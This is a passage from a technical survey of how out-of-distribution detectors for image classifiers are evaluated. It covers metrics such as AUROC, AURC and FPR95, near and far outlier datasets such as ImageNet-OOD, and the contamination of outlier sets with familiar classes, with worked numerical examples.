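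Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried AUTC on two real detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN on a DenseNet and SNGP. SNGP is a network with a special output layer that estimates its own uncertainty, so it is not a post-hoc score. The FPR95 columns below take ID as the positive class.

| Outliers | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | FPR95, ODIN | FPR95, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
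| TinyImageNet | 99.11% | 97.38% | 33.57% | 26.42% | 4.30% | 14.11% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89% | 99.09% | 35.21% | 16.13% | 11.40% | 5.02% |
| SVHN | 89.90% | 99.06% | about 40% | 18.32% | 50.92% | 4.95% |

AUROC and AUTC rank ODIN and SNGP differently only on TinyImageNet. SNGP has the better AUTC there, but it accepts more than three times as many outliers as ODIN at the 95% threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also moved the threshold to a value chosen on CIFAR-100, which they had set aside as validation outliers. The results changed most on the outlier set with the highest AUTC for each detector, which was SVHN for ODIN and TinyImageNet for SNGP. Those sets also had the lowest AUROC, so AUROC could have been used to identify them too. This evidence covers only two detectors and three outlier sets, and it does not favour AUTC over AUROC.

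Their advice about thresholds is sounder than the metric. They recommend choosing one threshold from ID data, or from outliers that aren't in the final test, and using it for every outlier set. The choice of threshold has a large effect in the SVHN row, where ODIN's two error rates are both 18.51% if the threshold is chosen on SVHN itself to make them equal, but ODIN misses half the SVHN images if the threshold is chosen from CIFAR-10 alone. FPR95 is already mostly consistent with this advice when ID images are the positive class, but not when outliers are.

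### Whether the classifier was right

AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 don't measure whether the system labels in-distribution (ID) images correctly. If the system accepts an ID photograph of a zebra but labels it a horse, the metrics count a success. If it declines the photograph, they count a mistake, even though declining spares the user a wrong answer.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that this contradicts the purpose most papers give for OOD detection, which is to catch a classifier's errors. They distinguish an "outlier label", which records whether an image comes from a new class, from a "failure label", which records whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Every answer to an outlier is wrong, so the two labels differ only on misclassified ID images, which are failures but not outliers. The outlier label is also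 hard to assign under covariate shift. Their example is a classifier that separates apes from bears and meets an ape of a breed missing from its training data. It is debatable whether that image is an outlier, but clear whether the classifier labelled it correctly.

One proposed metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), comes from selective classification. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and traces out the curve. AURC is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

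The nine scores from the AUROC example show how this differs from OOD detection. The ID images score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and the outliers score 7, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose the classifier mislabels the ID image that scores 5. Accepting the images one at a time from the top gives risks of

$$0,\;0,\;\tfrac13,\;\tfrac14,\;\tfrac25,\;\tfrac36,\;\tfrac37,\;\tfrac48,\;\tfrac59$$

and their average is 0.330. Now take a second score that is identical except that it gives the mislabelled image 0, below everything else. The sixth risk drops from 3/6 to 2/6, the others stay the same, and AURC improves to 0.311. But AUROC for ID against outliers falls from 0.80 to 0.65, because the mislabelled image now scores below all four outliers.

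When Jaeger and colleagues test on new classes, they make an exception and remove the misclassified ID images, so that the result reflects how well a score finds outliers. Under that rule, both scores in the example have an AURC of 0.281.

They compared scores from several research fields on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes. MSP, either plain or averaged over repeated passes with random parts of the network switched off, was best or close to best on all of these except new classes. The table shows AURC as a percentage for a vision transformer (an image network built from attention layers) trained on CIFAR-100.

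| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 1.42 | 2.14 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 6.90 | 8.34 |
| Unseen varieties of known groups | 7.00 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 as outliers | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| TinyImageNet as outliers | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| SVHN as outliers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

Mahalanobis is ahead on two of the three outlier sets and behind everywhere else. On the wildlife photographs, with some animals held out as new classes, it scored 36.0%, worse than MSP's 26.7%. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the popular OOD scores help only in a narrow range of shifts.

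They also found that MSP can look worse than it is because of rounding. At the usual 32-bit precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1, which creates ties among the most confident predictions. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 85.85% at 32 bits and 94.90% at 64 bits. Comparisons that compute MSP at 32 bits on a very confident network may therefore understate the baseline's performance.

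Like AUPR, AURC depends on the share of failures in the test set, because selective risk is one minus precision, with correctly labelled inputs as the positive class. Even a perfect score has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the system accepts every failure. If a share $f$ of the inputs are failures, the lowest possible AURC is $f+(1-f)\ln(1-f)$. The vision transformer labels about 8,250 of the 9,000 CIFAR-100 test images correctly, and the SVHN set has 26,032 images, so about 76% of the inputs in the SVHN test are failures. A perfect score would have an AURC of about 41.7% on this test, close to the 45.6% and 47.0% in the table. With the 10,000 TinyImageNet images, it would have an AURC of about 18.9%. Most of the difference between the SVHN and TinyImageNet rows comes from the size of the outlier sets.

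AURC also gives confident errors a very large weight. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes AURC as an average of the errors, each multiplied by $-\ln(1-G(s))$, where $G(s)$ is the share of inputs that score below $s$. An error at the boundary of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6, and one at the median score has a weight of 0.69. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted inputs. The weight on an error then falls linearly from 1 for the highest-scoring input to 0 for the lowest.

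For example, consider two scores that rank the same ten predictions from most to least confident, where two of the predictions are errors. One score ranks the errors 1st and 10th, and the other ranks them 4th and 5th. The first score puts 50% of the pairs of correct and wrong predictions in the right order, and the second only 37.5%. Lower is better for both AURC and AUGRC, yet AURC is much better for the second score (0.194 against 0.303), while AUGRC is better for the first (0.11 against 0.13). When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking on five of them. AURC's weighting may still suit a system that accepts only its most confident predictions, because confident errors matter most there.

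### The same scores under both targets

Krumpl and colleagues measured how MSP, KNN and GRAM treat misclassified images, averaging over 56 ResNet-50 networks and four groups of outlier sets.

| AUROC | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID against outliers | 90.72% | 89.13% | 89.67% |
| Misclassified ID against outliers | 67.70% | 83.96% | 89.66% |
| Correctly classified against misclassified ID | 84.75% | 63.15% | 50.03% |

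On correctly classified images, the three are within two points of each other. MSP drops by 23 points on misclassified images because it gives many of them low scores, much as it does outliers. GRAM treats right and wrong predictions alike, so its scores don't indicate which labels to trust. Across all 21 scores in the study, the gap between the first two rows averages about 10 points. Krumpl and colleagues prefer a small gap because it suggests that a detector responds to the shift itself and not to the classifier's mistakes. For Jaeger and colleagues' purpose, MSP's low scores for misclassified images are an advantage.

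The rows below combine these figures to show how much the choice of target matters. They are for a classifier with 76.19% accuracy, that of the standard ResNet-50 in the study, assuming that the averages above apply to it. The first row weights correct and misclassified ID images by their frequency. The other two compare correctly classified images with all failures, both misclassified ID images and outliers.

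| AUROC | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ID images against outliers | 85.2% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Correct against all failures, 50% of inputs outliers | 89.6% | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| Correct against all failures, 10% of inputs outliers | 86.7% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

The order of the three detectors reverses when they are used to detect failures instead of outliers. GRAM goes from best to worst, and its disadvantage grows as outliers become rarer, because misclassified ID images then make up a larger share of the failures. The ranking also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the averages stayed the same, MSP would overtake KNN at detecting outliers once accuracy passed about 91%, only because fewer misclassified images would remain to lower its result.

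### Do the scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, whereas Jaeger and colleagues object to the label that benchmarks use. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that finding inputs from a different distribution is a sensible goal, but argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes has no reason to learn what the task requires. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give, but neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

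Training rewards a network only for separating its classes, so one trained on cats and dogs needs only the features that tell them apart. An airplane may share some of those features with cats or dogs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used the dataset's dogs as outliers. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

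They then tried to estimate how much error no score could remove. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID images and outliers, which a real detector could not do, and tested it on held-out images. They treat the errors this "oracle" still made as irreducible. Even for a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, a set of hard new classes, was above 5%. This is an estimate rather than a strict limit, because a score with a curved boundary, such as KNN, could in principle separate features that a linear classifier cannot.

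A second part of the error comes from features that are useful for some outliers and useless for others. Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis to the directions in feature space that worked best for each outlier set, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so nobody can choose the right directions without knowing which outliers will arrive.

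The argument against logit scores is that being unsure of an image's label is different from being unsure whether it comes from the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested such images against ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the logit scores was only about 60%. Networks can also be confident about out-of-distribution images. On the striped patterns in Textures, they were as confident as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and every logit score tested performed at about chance.

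Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies don't remove the mismatch. Adding feature and logit scores together helps on only some outlier sets. Training the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection on most of the new-class sets they tried, but lowered accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10 points. An extra "none of these" class worked only when the outliers in training resembled those in the test. Ensembles and Bayesian methods, which estimate uncertainty about a model's parameters, become less useful as ID data accumulates, because that uncertainty shrinks even though new classes still exist.

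Someone who wants to keep separate OOD metrics can accept most of this. An imperfect indicator can still be useful, and measuring how well it separates ID images from outliers shows whether it is. Li and colleagues measure this with AUROC and FPR95, and every failure they report is visible in those metrics once the outlier set contains the difficult cases. They also say that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection. Their results are therefore a stronger objection to claims that a score detects outliers in general than to the metrics.

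Measuring the two kinds of error separately is also useful because they may need different fixes. A blurry zebra may need a second look or a better photograph, while a run of giraffes may mean that the classifier needs a new class. If a single failure metric combines both errors, an engineer can't tell from a poor value which one to fix. For the networks in Krumpl and colleagues' study, GRAM could screen for outliers and MSP could then flag doubtful labels among the accepted images. An AUROC for outliers alone would measure how well the first step works, and a risk-coverage curve on ID images would do the same for the second. Testing the whole system would still require a realistic mixture of inputs and thresholds fixed in advance.

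## Choosing near and far outlier datasets

Any image that shows none of the in-distribution (ID) classes can serve as an outlier, and for years researchers mostly used whatever datasets were available. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 87% used CIFAR-10 as either the ID or the OOD set. SVHN, which contains house numbers, appeared in 57%, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, in 56%. Digits are easy to tell from photographs of trucks, and by 2022 results on some of these tests were above 99%, which left little room to compare methods.

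Many researchers divide outlier sets into near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD sets, which plainly differ from it. They expect near sets to be harder to detect. However, different ways of judging resemblance can put the same dataset in different groups.

### The groups in OpenOOD

In the first version of *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call an outlier dataset near if it differs from the ID data only by semantic shift, and far if it also has an obvious covariate shift, such as a different style.

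Whether an outlier dataset is near or far depends on the in-distribution (ID) dataset. CIFAR-10 is near when the ID dataset is CIFAR-100, because both consist of small photographs of objects, and far when the ID dataset is MNIST. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, is near for MNIST because their backgrounds look alike, and far for CIFAR-10.

Version 1.5 has these groups:

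| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the two CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues still group the outlier datasets by image content. Near sets show specific objects such as bottles and apples, while far sets show digits, patterns or scenes. The only change from the first version is that SVHN replaces Fashion-MNIST.

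OpenOOD v1.5 changed the rule for ImageNet-1K. It argues that the 1,000 classes are so varied that nobody can say clearly which other classes are close to them, so it grouped the outlier sets by how well detectors performed on them and called the hard ones near. The first version had named only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far, which left iNaturalist and OpenImage-O among the near sets. Both are far in version 1.5. An average "near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet" therefore measures something different in each version.

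The five ImageNet sets hold the following images:

- SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 classes, taken from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection of which ImageNet-1K is a part.
- NINCO has 5,879 images that its makers picked by hand to keep out familiar classes.
- iNaturalist is a sample of 10,000 photographs of species.
- Textures has 5,640 close-ups of surfaces and patterns, such as stripes, in 47 categories.
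- OpenImage-O has 17,632 photographs from Open Images, a dataset for object detection, and people checked these by hand too. OpenOOD sets 1,763 of them aside for tuning.

Grouping by difficulty is practical, but it makes one finding partly circular. Zhang and colleagues cite the large AUROC gap between the near and far sets as a sign that the groups differ in difficulty. Since they formed the groups by looking at detector performance, a gap was to be expected. The gap does not show that SSB-hard and NINCO are closer to ImageNet in any other sense.

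Grouping by content has the opposite problem, because the labels need not match the difficulty. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with the OpenOOD sets:

| Outlier set | Group | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 87.19% | 83.59% |
| TinyImageNet | near | 88.87% | 84.81% |
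| Places365 | far | 88.92% | 84.90% |
| Textures | far | 89.89% | 92.69% |
| SVHN | far | 91.46% | 91.19% |
| MNIST | far | 92.63% | 90.10% |

Places365 is about as hard to detect as TinyImageNet for both scores. If Zhang and colleagues had applied their ImageNet rule to this network, they might well have put Places365 in the near group.

### Close in meaning, close in features, or hard for a model

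The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) ranks ImageNet-21K classes by how far they are in meaning from the ImageNet-1K classes. It measures this distance in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The closest classes form SSB-hard, and the most distant form an easy half. The ranking doesn't use a neural network, so it does not favour any detector in advance. But classes that are far apart in the tree can look the same. For example, the ImageNet-21K class "basin" is far from the ImageNet-1K class "lakeside" in the tree, yet many photographs of the two are indistinguishable.

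Feature distance comes closer to measuring appearance. To compute it, one passes each outlier through a trained network and finds the distance from its feature vector to that of the closest ID image. The result depends on the network, so it is best to use a different one from the classifier being tested. Otherwise "near" is defined by the same distance that scores such as KNN use.

The third meaning, hard for a given model, is the riskiest one to use for picking individual images. ImageNet-O consists of 2,000 ImageNet-21K images that fall outside the 1,000 familiar classes but that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. Such a set is useful for finding a network's weaknesses, but it is unfair to that network in a comparison with others.

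Building a test set from one network's mistakes biases the comparison against that network. Suppose networks X and Y each wrongly accept 3,000 of 10,000 candidate outliers, a false positive rate of 30%, and 2,000 of the accepted images are the same. If a test set contains only the 3,000 images that X accepted, then at the same thresholds X's false positive rate is 100% by construction, while Y's is 67% (2,000 of 3,000). A set built from Y's mistakes would reverse these rates. The same bias affects comparisons between scores. Keeping only outliers with high softmax confidence puts MSP at a disadvantage to scores that make different mistakes.

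Results on CLIP fit this account. CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions, classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. Liang, Hou and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-1K without further training. The MCM column in their results is MSP computed from CLIP's similarities.

| Outlier set | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 73.59% | 74.35% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 78.33% | 78.67% |
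| ImageNet-O | 79.52% | 77.85% |

ImageNet-O is the easiest of the three for MCM and the only one on which MCM beats the maximum logit. Images that fooled a ResNet-50's softmax evidently fooled CLIP's less. The table has no ResNet-50 results, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the filtering.

OpenOOD's ImageNet grouping is less exposed to this bias because Zhang and colleagues sorted whole datasets by the results of many detectors instead of picking out single images.

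### Drawing the line between ID and OOD classes

When a test uses two datasets, researchers also have to decide which classes of the second count as new. They usually remove classes whose names appear in both and treat the rest as outliers. Recalcati and colleagues show that this can be a poor match for what a classifier does. They used a ResNet-50 trained on the scenes of Places365, so scenes were ID, and took most of their outliers from ImageNet, which is organised by object. The classifier labelled ImageNet's "alp" as a mountain and its "mountain tent" as a campsite. Both labels are reasonable, but under the usual approach the detector should have rejected both images.

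They built several test sets with the same classifier:

- The easiest had SVHN house numbers as outliers.
- The next had ImageNet as outliers, without the 32 classes it shares with Places365.
- Three more moved the ImageNet classes closest to a Places365 class in WordNet over to the ID side. A strict similarity threshold moved 56 classes, and looser ones moved 90 and 140.
- For the last two, they labelled classes by hand. An ImageNet class counted as ID if it appears in Places365 or names an object typical of one of its scenes, which moved 356 classes. These sets also included images from SUN397, another scene dataset.

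The table shows AUROC for three detectors on five of the seven sets. OODL uses features from one layer of the classifier to fit a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around familiar examples.

| Test set | MSP | Maximum logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.79% | 99.02% | 99.81% |
| ImageNet without shared names | 64.40% | 69.79% | 71.30% |
| WordNet split, 56 classes moved | 63.99% | 68.91% | 70.93% |
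| WordNet split, 140 classes moved | 62.28% | 66.29% | 69.54% |
| Labelled by hand, first version | 69.56% | 75.87% | 67.49% |

OODL leads on the first four sets, and its lead over the maximum logit grows from 1.5 to 3.3 points as more classes count as ID under WordNet. With the hand labels, OODL ranks last, 8.4 points behind the maximum logit. The choice of detector would therefore depend on whether the WordNet splits or the hand labels were used.

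WordNet labels and hand labels differ partly because they capture different relations. WordNet similarity mainly reflects whether two things are of a similar kind. A bed is furniture and a bedroom is a room, so they are not very similar in WordNet. A person labelling by hand would count the bed as familiar, because nearly every photograph of a bedroom contains one.

Recalcati and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reversal. The support vector machine may struggle when the boundary between familiar and new is complicated. The hand labels may also share the classifier's biases, which would favor logit scores. For example, the classifier confidently assigns most dogs to a veterinary office or a kennel, which improves a logit score's results if the person labelling also counted the dogs as familiar.

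But the hand-labelled sets differ in more than their labels. SUN397 supplies about 63% of the ID images in the first set, and OODL may have reacted to images from a new source. The study also used only one classifier. It therefore shows that the choice of test set can reverse a ranking, but not how much the labelling contributed.

### When far also means a different style

Under the first OpenOOD rule, a far set differs from the ID data in both class and style. If a detector does well on such a set, we can't tell which difference it responded to. This matters because a detector should not reject images for covariate shift alone, which is why full-spectrum tests count images with a changed style as ID. Several ImageNet outlier sets have the same confound, since their images come from sources other than ImageNet or cover a narrow subject, as iNaturalist and Textures do.

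Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a dataset that changes the class and keeps the style as constant as possible. They took all its images from ImageNet-21K, whose collection process was the same as ImageNet-1K's, and then removed everything that might be familiar:

1. They dropped the 1,000 ID classes and everything above or below them in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for instance, because it can include the ID class "ice cream".
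2. They dropped all classes under "organism". The tree mixes biological groups with everyday ones such as "herbivore", which includes the cattle in ImageNet-1K without being linked to them.
3. This left 5,074 classes, too many to compare with every ID class. They kept the 2,874 that share a direct parent with an ID class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave", and compared 13,831 pairs of classes by looking at example images. They selected 1,000 classes that people can tell apart from their ID neighbours.
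4. They removed classes that a network could treat as a variant of a familiar one. A network that has learned only dogs and vehicles may really have learned animals and vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a new kind of animal within a known group.
5. Finally, they inspected the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet-1K in the features of a ResNet-50 and discarded those that people could not distinguish from it. This also removed whole classes, such as "aqualung", whose photographs nearly all show a scuba diver, which is an ID class.

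ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors. It contains no animals, so it could not include the giraffe from the opening example. Conclusions from it apply most directly to new kinds of objects and food.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared semantic with covariate shift using ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-OOD images have unfamiliar classes in a familiar style, while ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, so its classes are familiar but its style is not. A plain comparison would be unfair if one dataset were further from ImageNet, so they measured the distance from each image to its closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They then divided each dataset into 100 subsets of images at similar distances and computed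 the AUROC of each subset against ImageNet-1K.

More distant subsets were easier to detect. But at similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R images, which they should have accepted, better than ImageNet-OOD images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky fitted a line to AUROC against distance for each dataset and compared the intercepts. For Energy, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals did not overlap for ViM or ReAct either, but they did for MSP. Each intercept is the predicted AUROC at distance zero, so the difference between them equals the gap at other distances only if the two lines are parallel. The overlap for MSP also doesn't prove that it ignores style.

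A test on untrained networks supports this. A network with random weights has learned no classes, so it has no basis for separating familiar images from outliers, and every score should have an AUROC of about 50%. On five untrained ResNet-50s, the AUROC was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD and above 50% for blurred ImageNet photographs, and it tended to fall below 50% for noisy photographs and ImageNet-R images. The scores therefore responded to blur, noise and drawing style without any training.

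**The effect on rankings.** The next table gives the average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks, including ResNets and DenseNets. In the last two rows, the ID images are renditions and sketches of familiar classes.

| Comparison (ID against outliers) | MSP | Energy | ViM | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | 84.6% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.8% | 63.4% |
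| ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | 48.0% | 38.9% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch against ImageNet-OOD | 46.4% | 39.9% | 31.8% | 36.9% |

On OpenImage-O, Energy beats MSP by 3.0 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, Energy leads by only 0.1 points, ViM has no lead, and none of the nine scores in the study beats MSP by as much as one point. In the last two rows, all four scores are below 50%, though MSP is the least affected. This means that a photograph of a new object is usually scored as more familiar than a sketch of a known one.

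If the threshold rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejects 18% of the ordinary ImageNet images that the classifier labels correctly, and Energy rejects 19.3%. Of the ImageNet-R images that the classifier labels correctly, MSP rejects 41.9%, Energy 61.2%, ViM 68.8% and ReAct 68.0%.

Judging by the images on which ViM and MSP disagreed most, ViM seems to have led on OpenImage-O because it tended to give low scores to images that look like textures, which are more common there than in ImageNet-OOD. ASH similarly tended to give low scores to images that contain text.

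Comparing OpenImage-O with ImageNet-OOD gives weaker evidence than the matched-distance test, because the two sets differ in both classes and style. ReAct's result also needs some caution, because Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used the constants from each score's original paper on all 13 networks, and a cap that works on one network may not suit another. That would also help explain why ReAct trails MSP even on OpenImage-O. The equal results of MSP, Energy and ViM on ImageNet-OOD are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that part of the progress measured on earlier ImageNet benchmarks was in detecting a change of style or source.

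### Resemblance to one part of the image

All the definitions so far assume that outliers are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the opposite is true. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later work found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

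Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without markings. Their test outliers were photographs with ink marks or colour charts. These are covariate shifts, but they count them as OOD because the markings harm the classifier. Its accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink. They sorted the markings by whether their colour resembled that of the lesions, which are reddish brown on average.

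Red ink was easier to detect than black ink, although it looks more like the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. For the Mahalanobis score, AUROC was 31.5% higher on red ink. Black ink would therefore be the nearer outlier for this score if nearness were defined by difficulty, even though red ink is nearer in colour.

Real images with red and black ink could differ in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally, and most methods still did worse on the dissimilar colours. In another experiment, they changed the region of interest instead. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test images as outliers. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better, and its AUROC fell by 6.31% on average as the squares went from bright to dark. When they trained new networks on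 images with darkened hearts, the score detected dark squares better, and its AUROC fell by 4.28% as the squares went from dark to bright. The squares covered 1% of the image in both cases, so their size cannot explain the reversal.

The study covered 40 detection methods. On the real skin images, average AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones, by 7.1 points for scores that use hidden-layer features and by 1.5 points for scores that use the network's output or last feature layer. One of the largest gaps was on photographs of metal nuts, where KNN had an AUROC of 71.0% for ink coloured like the nut and 36.9% for other ink, though that test had only 16 outlier images. The effect depends on the marking being hard to spot, and Anthony and colleagues left out colour charts that filled more than a tenth of the image because every colour was easy to detect at that size. They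 inferred the region of interest from the diagnostic task and did not measure which parts of the image each network used.

The formula for the Mahalanobis score may explain this. The score uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so a shift of size $d$ along a principal direction in which the training features have variance $v$ adds $d^2/v$ to the squared distance. A shift of 3 adds 9 if the variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 9. Anthony and colleagues found that feature directions with higher variance tended to be better at separating similar from dissimilar colours (a rank correlation of 0.47). A large change of colour can therefore have little effect on the score.

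Researchers removed the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features before computing the scores. They identified these directions on images with colour charts and tested the removal on images with ink. The gap between similar and dissimilar colours became notably smaller for several feature-based scores. The method needs example outliers already sorted by colour, which few people will have before deployment. Randomly varying the colours of the training images needs no such examples, but it narrowed the gap for some scores and widened it for others, and the strongest version reduced classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

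## Outlier sets that contain familiar classes

An outlier set, whether near or far, should contain none of the classifier's own classes. Many sets do contain images of these classes, which are usually called ID contamination. They distort the results because FPR95 counts every accepted image in an outlier set as a mistake. If zebra is one of the classifier's classes and the set includes a zebra, a detector that correctly accepts it gets a worse result.

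### How contamination changes the result

Suppose a share $c$ of an outlier set shows ID classes. Let $a$ be the share of those images that a detector accepts at its 95% threshold, and $f$ the share of true outliers that it accepts. With ID as the positive class,

$$\text{measured FPR95}=c\,a+(1-c)\,f=f+c\,(a-f)$$

The evaluation is meant to estimate $f$, so the error is $c\,(a-f)$. A perfect detector has $f=0$. If the contaminating images look like ordinary ID images, it accepts 95% of them, so its measured FPR95 is $0.95c$, or 38% with 40% contamination. A detector that guesses accepts 95% of everything, so $a=f$ and contamination doesn't change its result. The error therefore grows as the detector gets better at telling familiar images from outliers.

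Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector E accepts 10% of true outliers and 95% of the familiar-class images in the outlier set, while detector F accepts 20% and 50%. E is clearly better, but at 40% contamination its measured FPR95 is 44% and F's is 32%. F ranks ahead of E once contamination passes about 18%.

Contamination also lowers AUROC. AUROC is an average over pairs, so a share $c$ of the pairs compares one familiar image with another. If the detector ranks those pairs correctly half the time and all other pairs correctly every time, its AUROC is $1-c/2$, or 80% at 40% contamination.

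A weaker network may behave like F because it fails to recognise the familiar object. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. The flying fox, a large bat, is not an ImageNet-1K class, but "orange" is. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image. A ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

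This example depends on a strict definition from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who call an image OOD only if it shows no ID object anywhere, even in the background. Someone who wanted to identify the animal in the photograph would prefer that the detector reject the image. If the definition considered only the main subject, fewer images would count as contaminated.

### Relabelling the outliers for CIFAR-10

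*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to fix the problem. It examined a popular small-image test with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and TinyImageNet as the outliers. About 15% of the TinyImageNet test images show a CIFAR-10 class. For example, TinyImageNet has six dog breeds and three kinds of cat, and CIFAR-10 has dog and cat classes. Yang and colleagues moved such images to the ID side, first by class and then by hand where a familiar object appeared under an unrelated label. They then retested published detectors, all on DenseNets. One of them, MCD, trains the network on extra outliers, so it is not a post-hoc score.

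| Detector | FPR95, original | FPR95, relabelled | AUROC, original | AUROC, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.56% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| MCD | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

If the detectors had scored the TinyImageNet dogs and cats as familiar, their AUROC could not have been much above 92.5%. The original results were higher than that, so the detectors must have rejected most of those images while accepting the dogs and cats in CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues suggest that the detectors were responding to small differences between the two image sources.

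A rough calculation supports this. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so relabelling gives about 11,500 ID images, 1,500 of them from TinyImageNet. A detector that responds only to the source accepts all the CIFAR-10 images first. To reach 95% of the ID set, it must also accept about 925 of the 1,500, or 62%. It would accept the same share of the remaining TinyImageNet images, so its FPR95 would be about 62%, in the middle of the reported range. The same assumption predicts an AUROC of about 93.5%, higher than any of the relabelled values, so something else probably contributed to the drop.

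### The ImageNet audit

Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet and checked them for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They skipped unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

Outlier sets can have two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, a whole class of the outlier set overlaps with an ImageNet class. For example, the scene dataset Places has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet-1K has "hay". In incidental contamination, the class is not in ImageNet, but an image also shows an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky".

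Comparing class names finds only some of the familiar objects in an outlier set. An earlier cleaned version of Textures dropped four categories that match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", but about 20% of its images still showed familiar objects. The "striped" category, for instance, often shows zebras.

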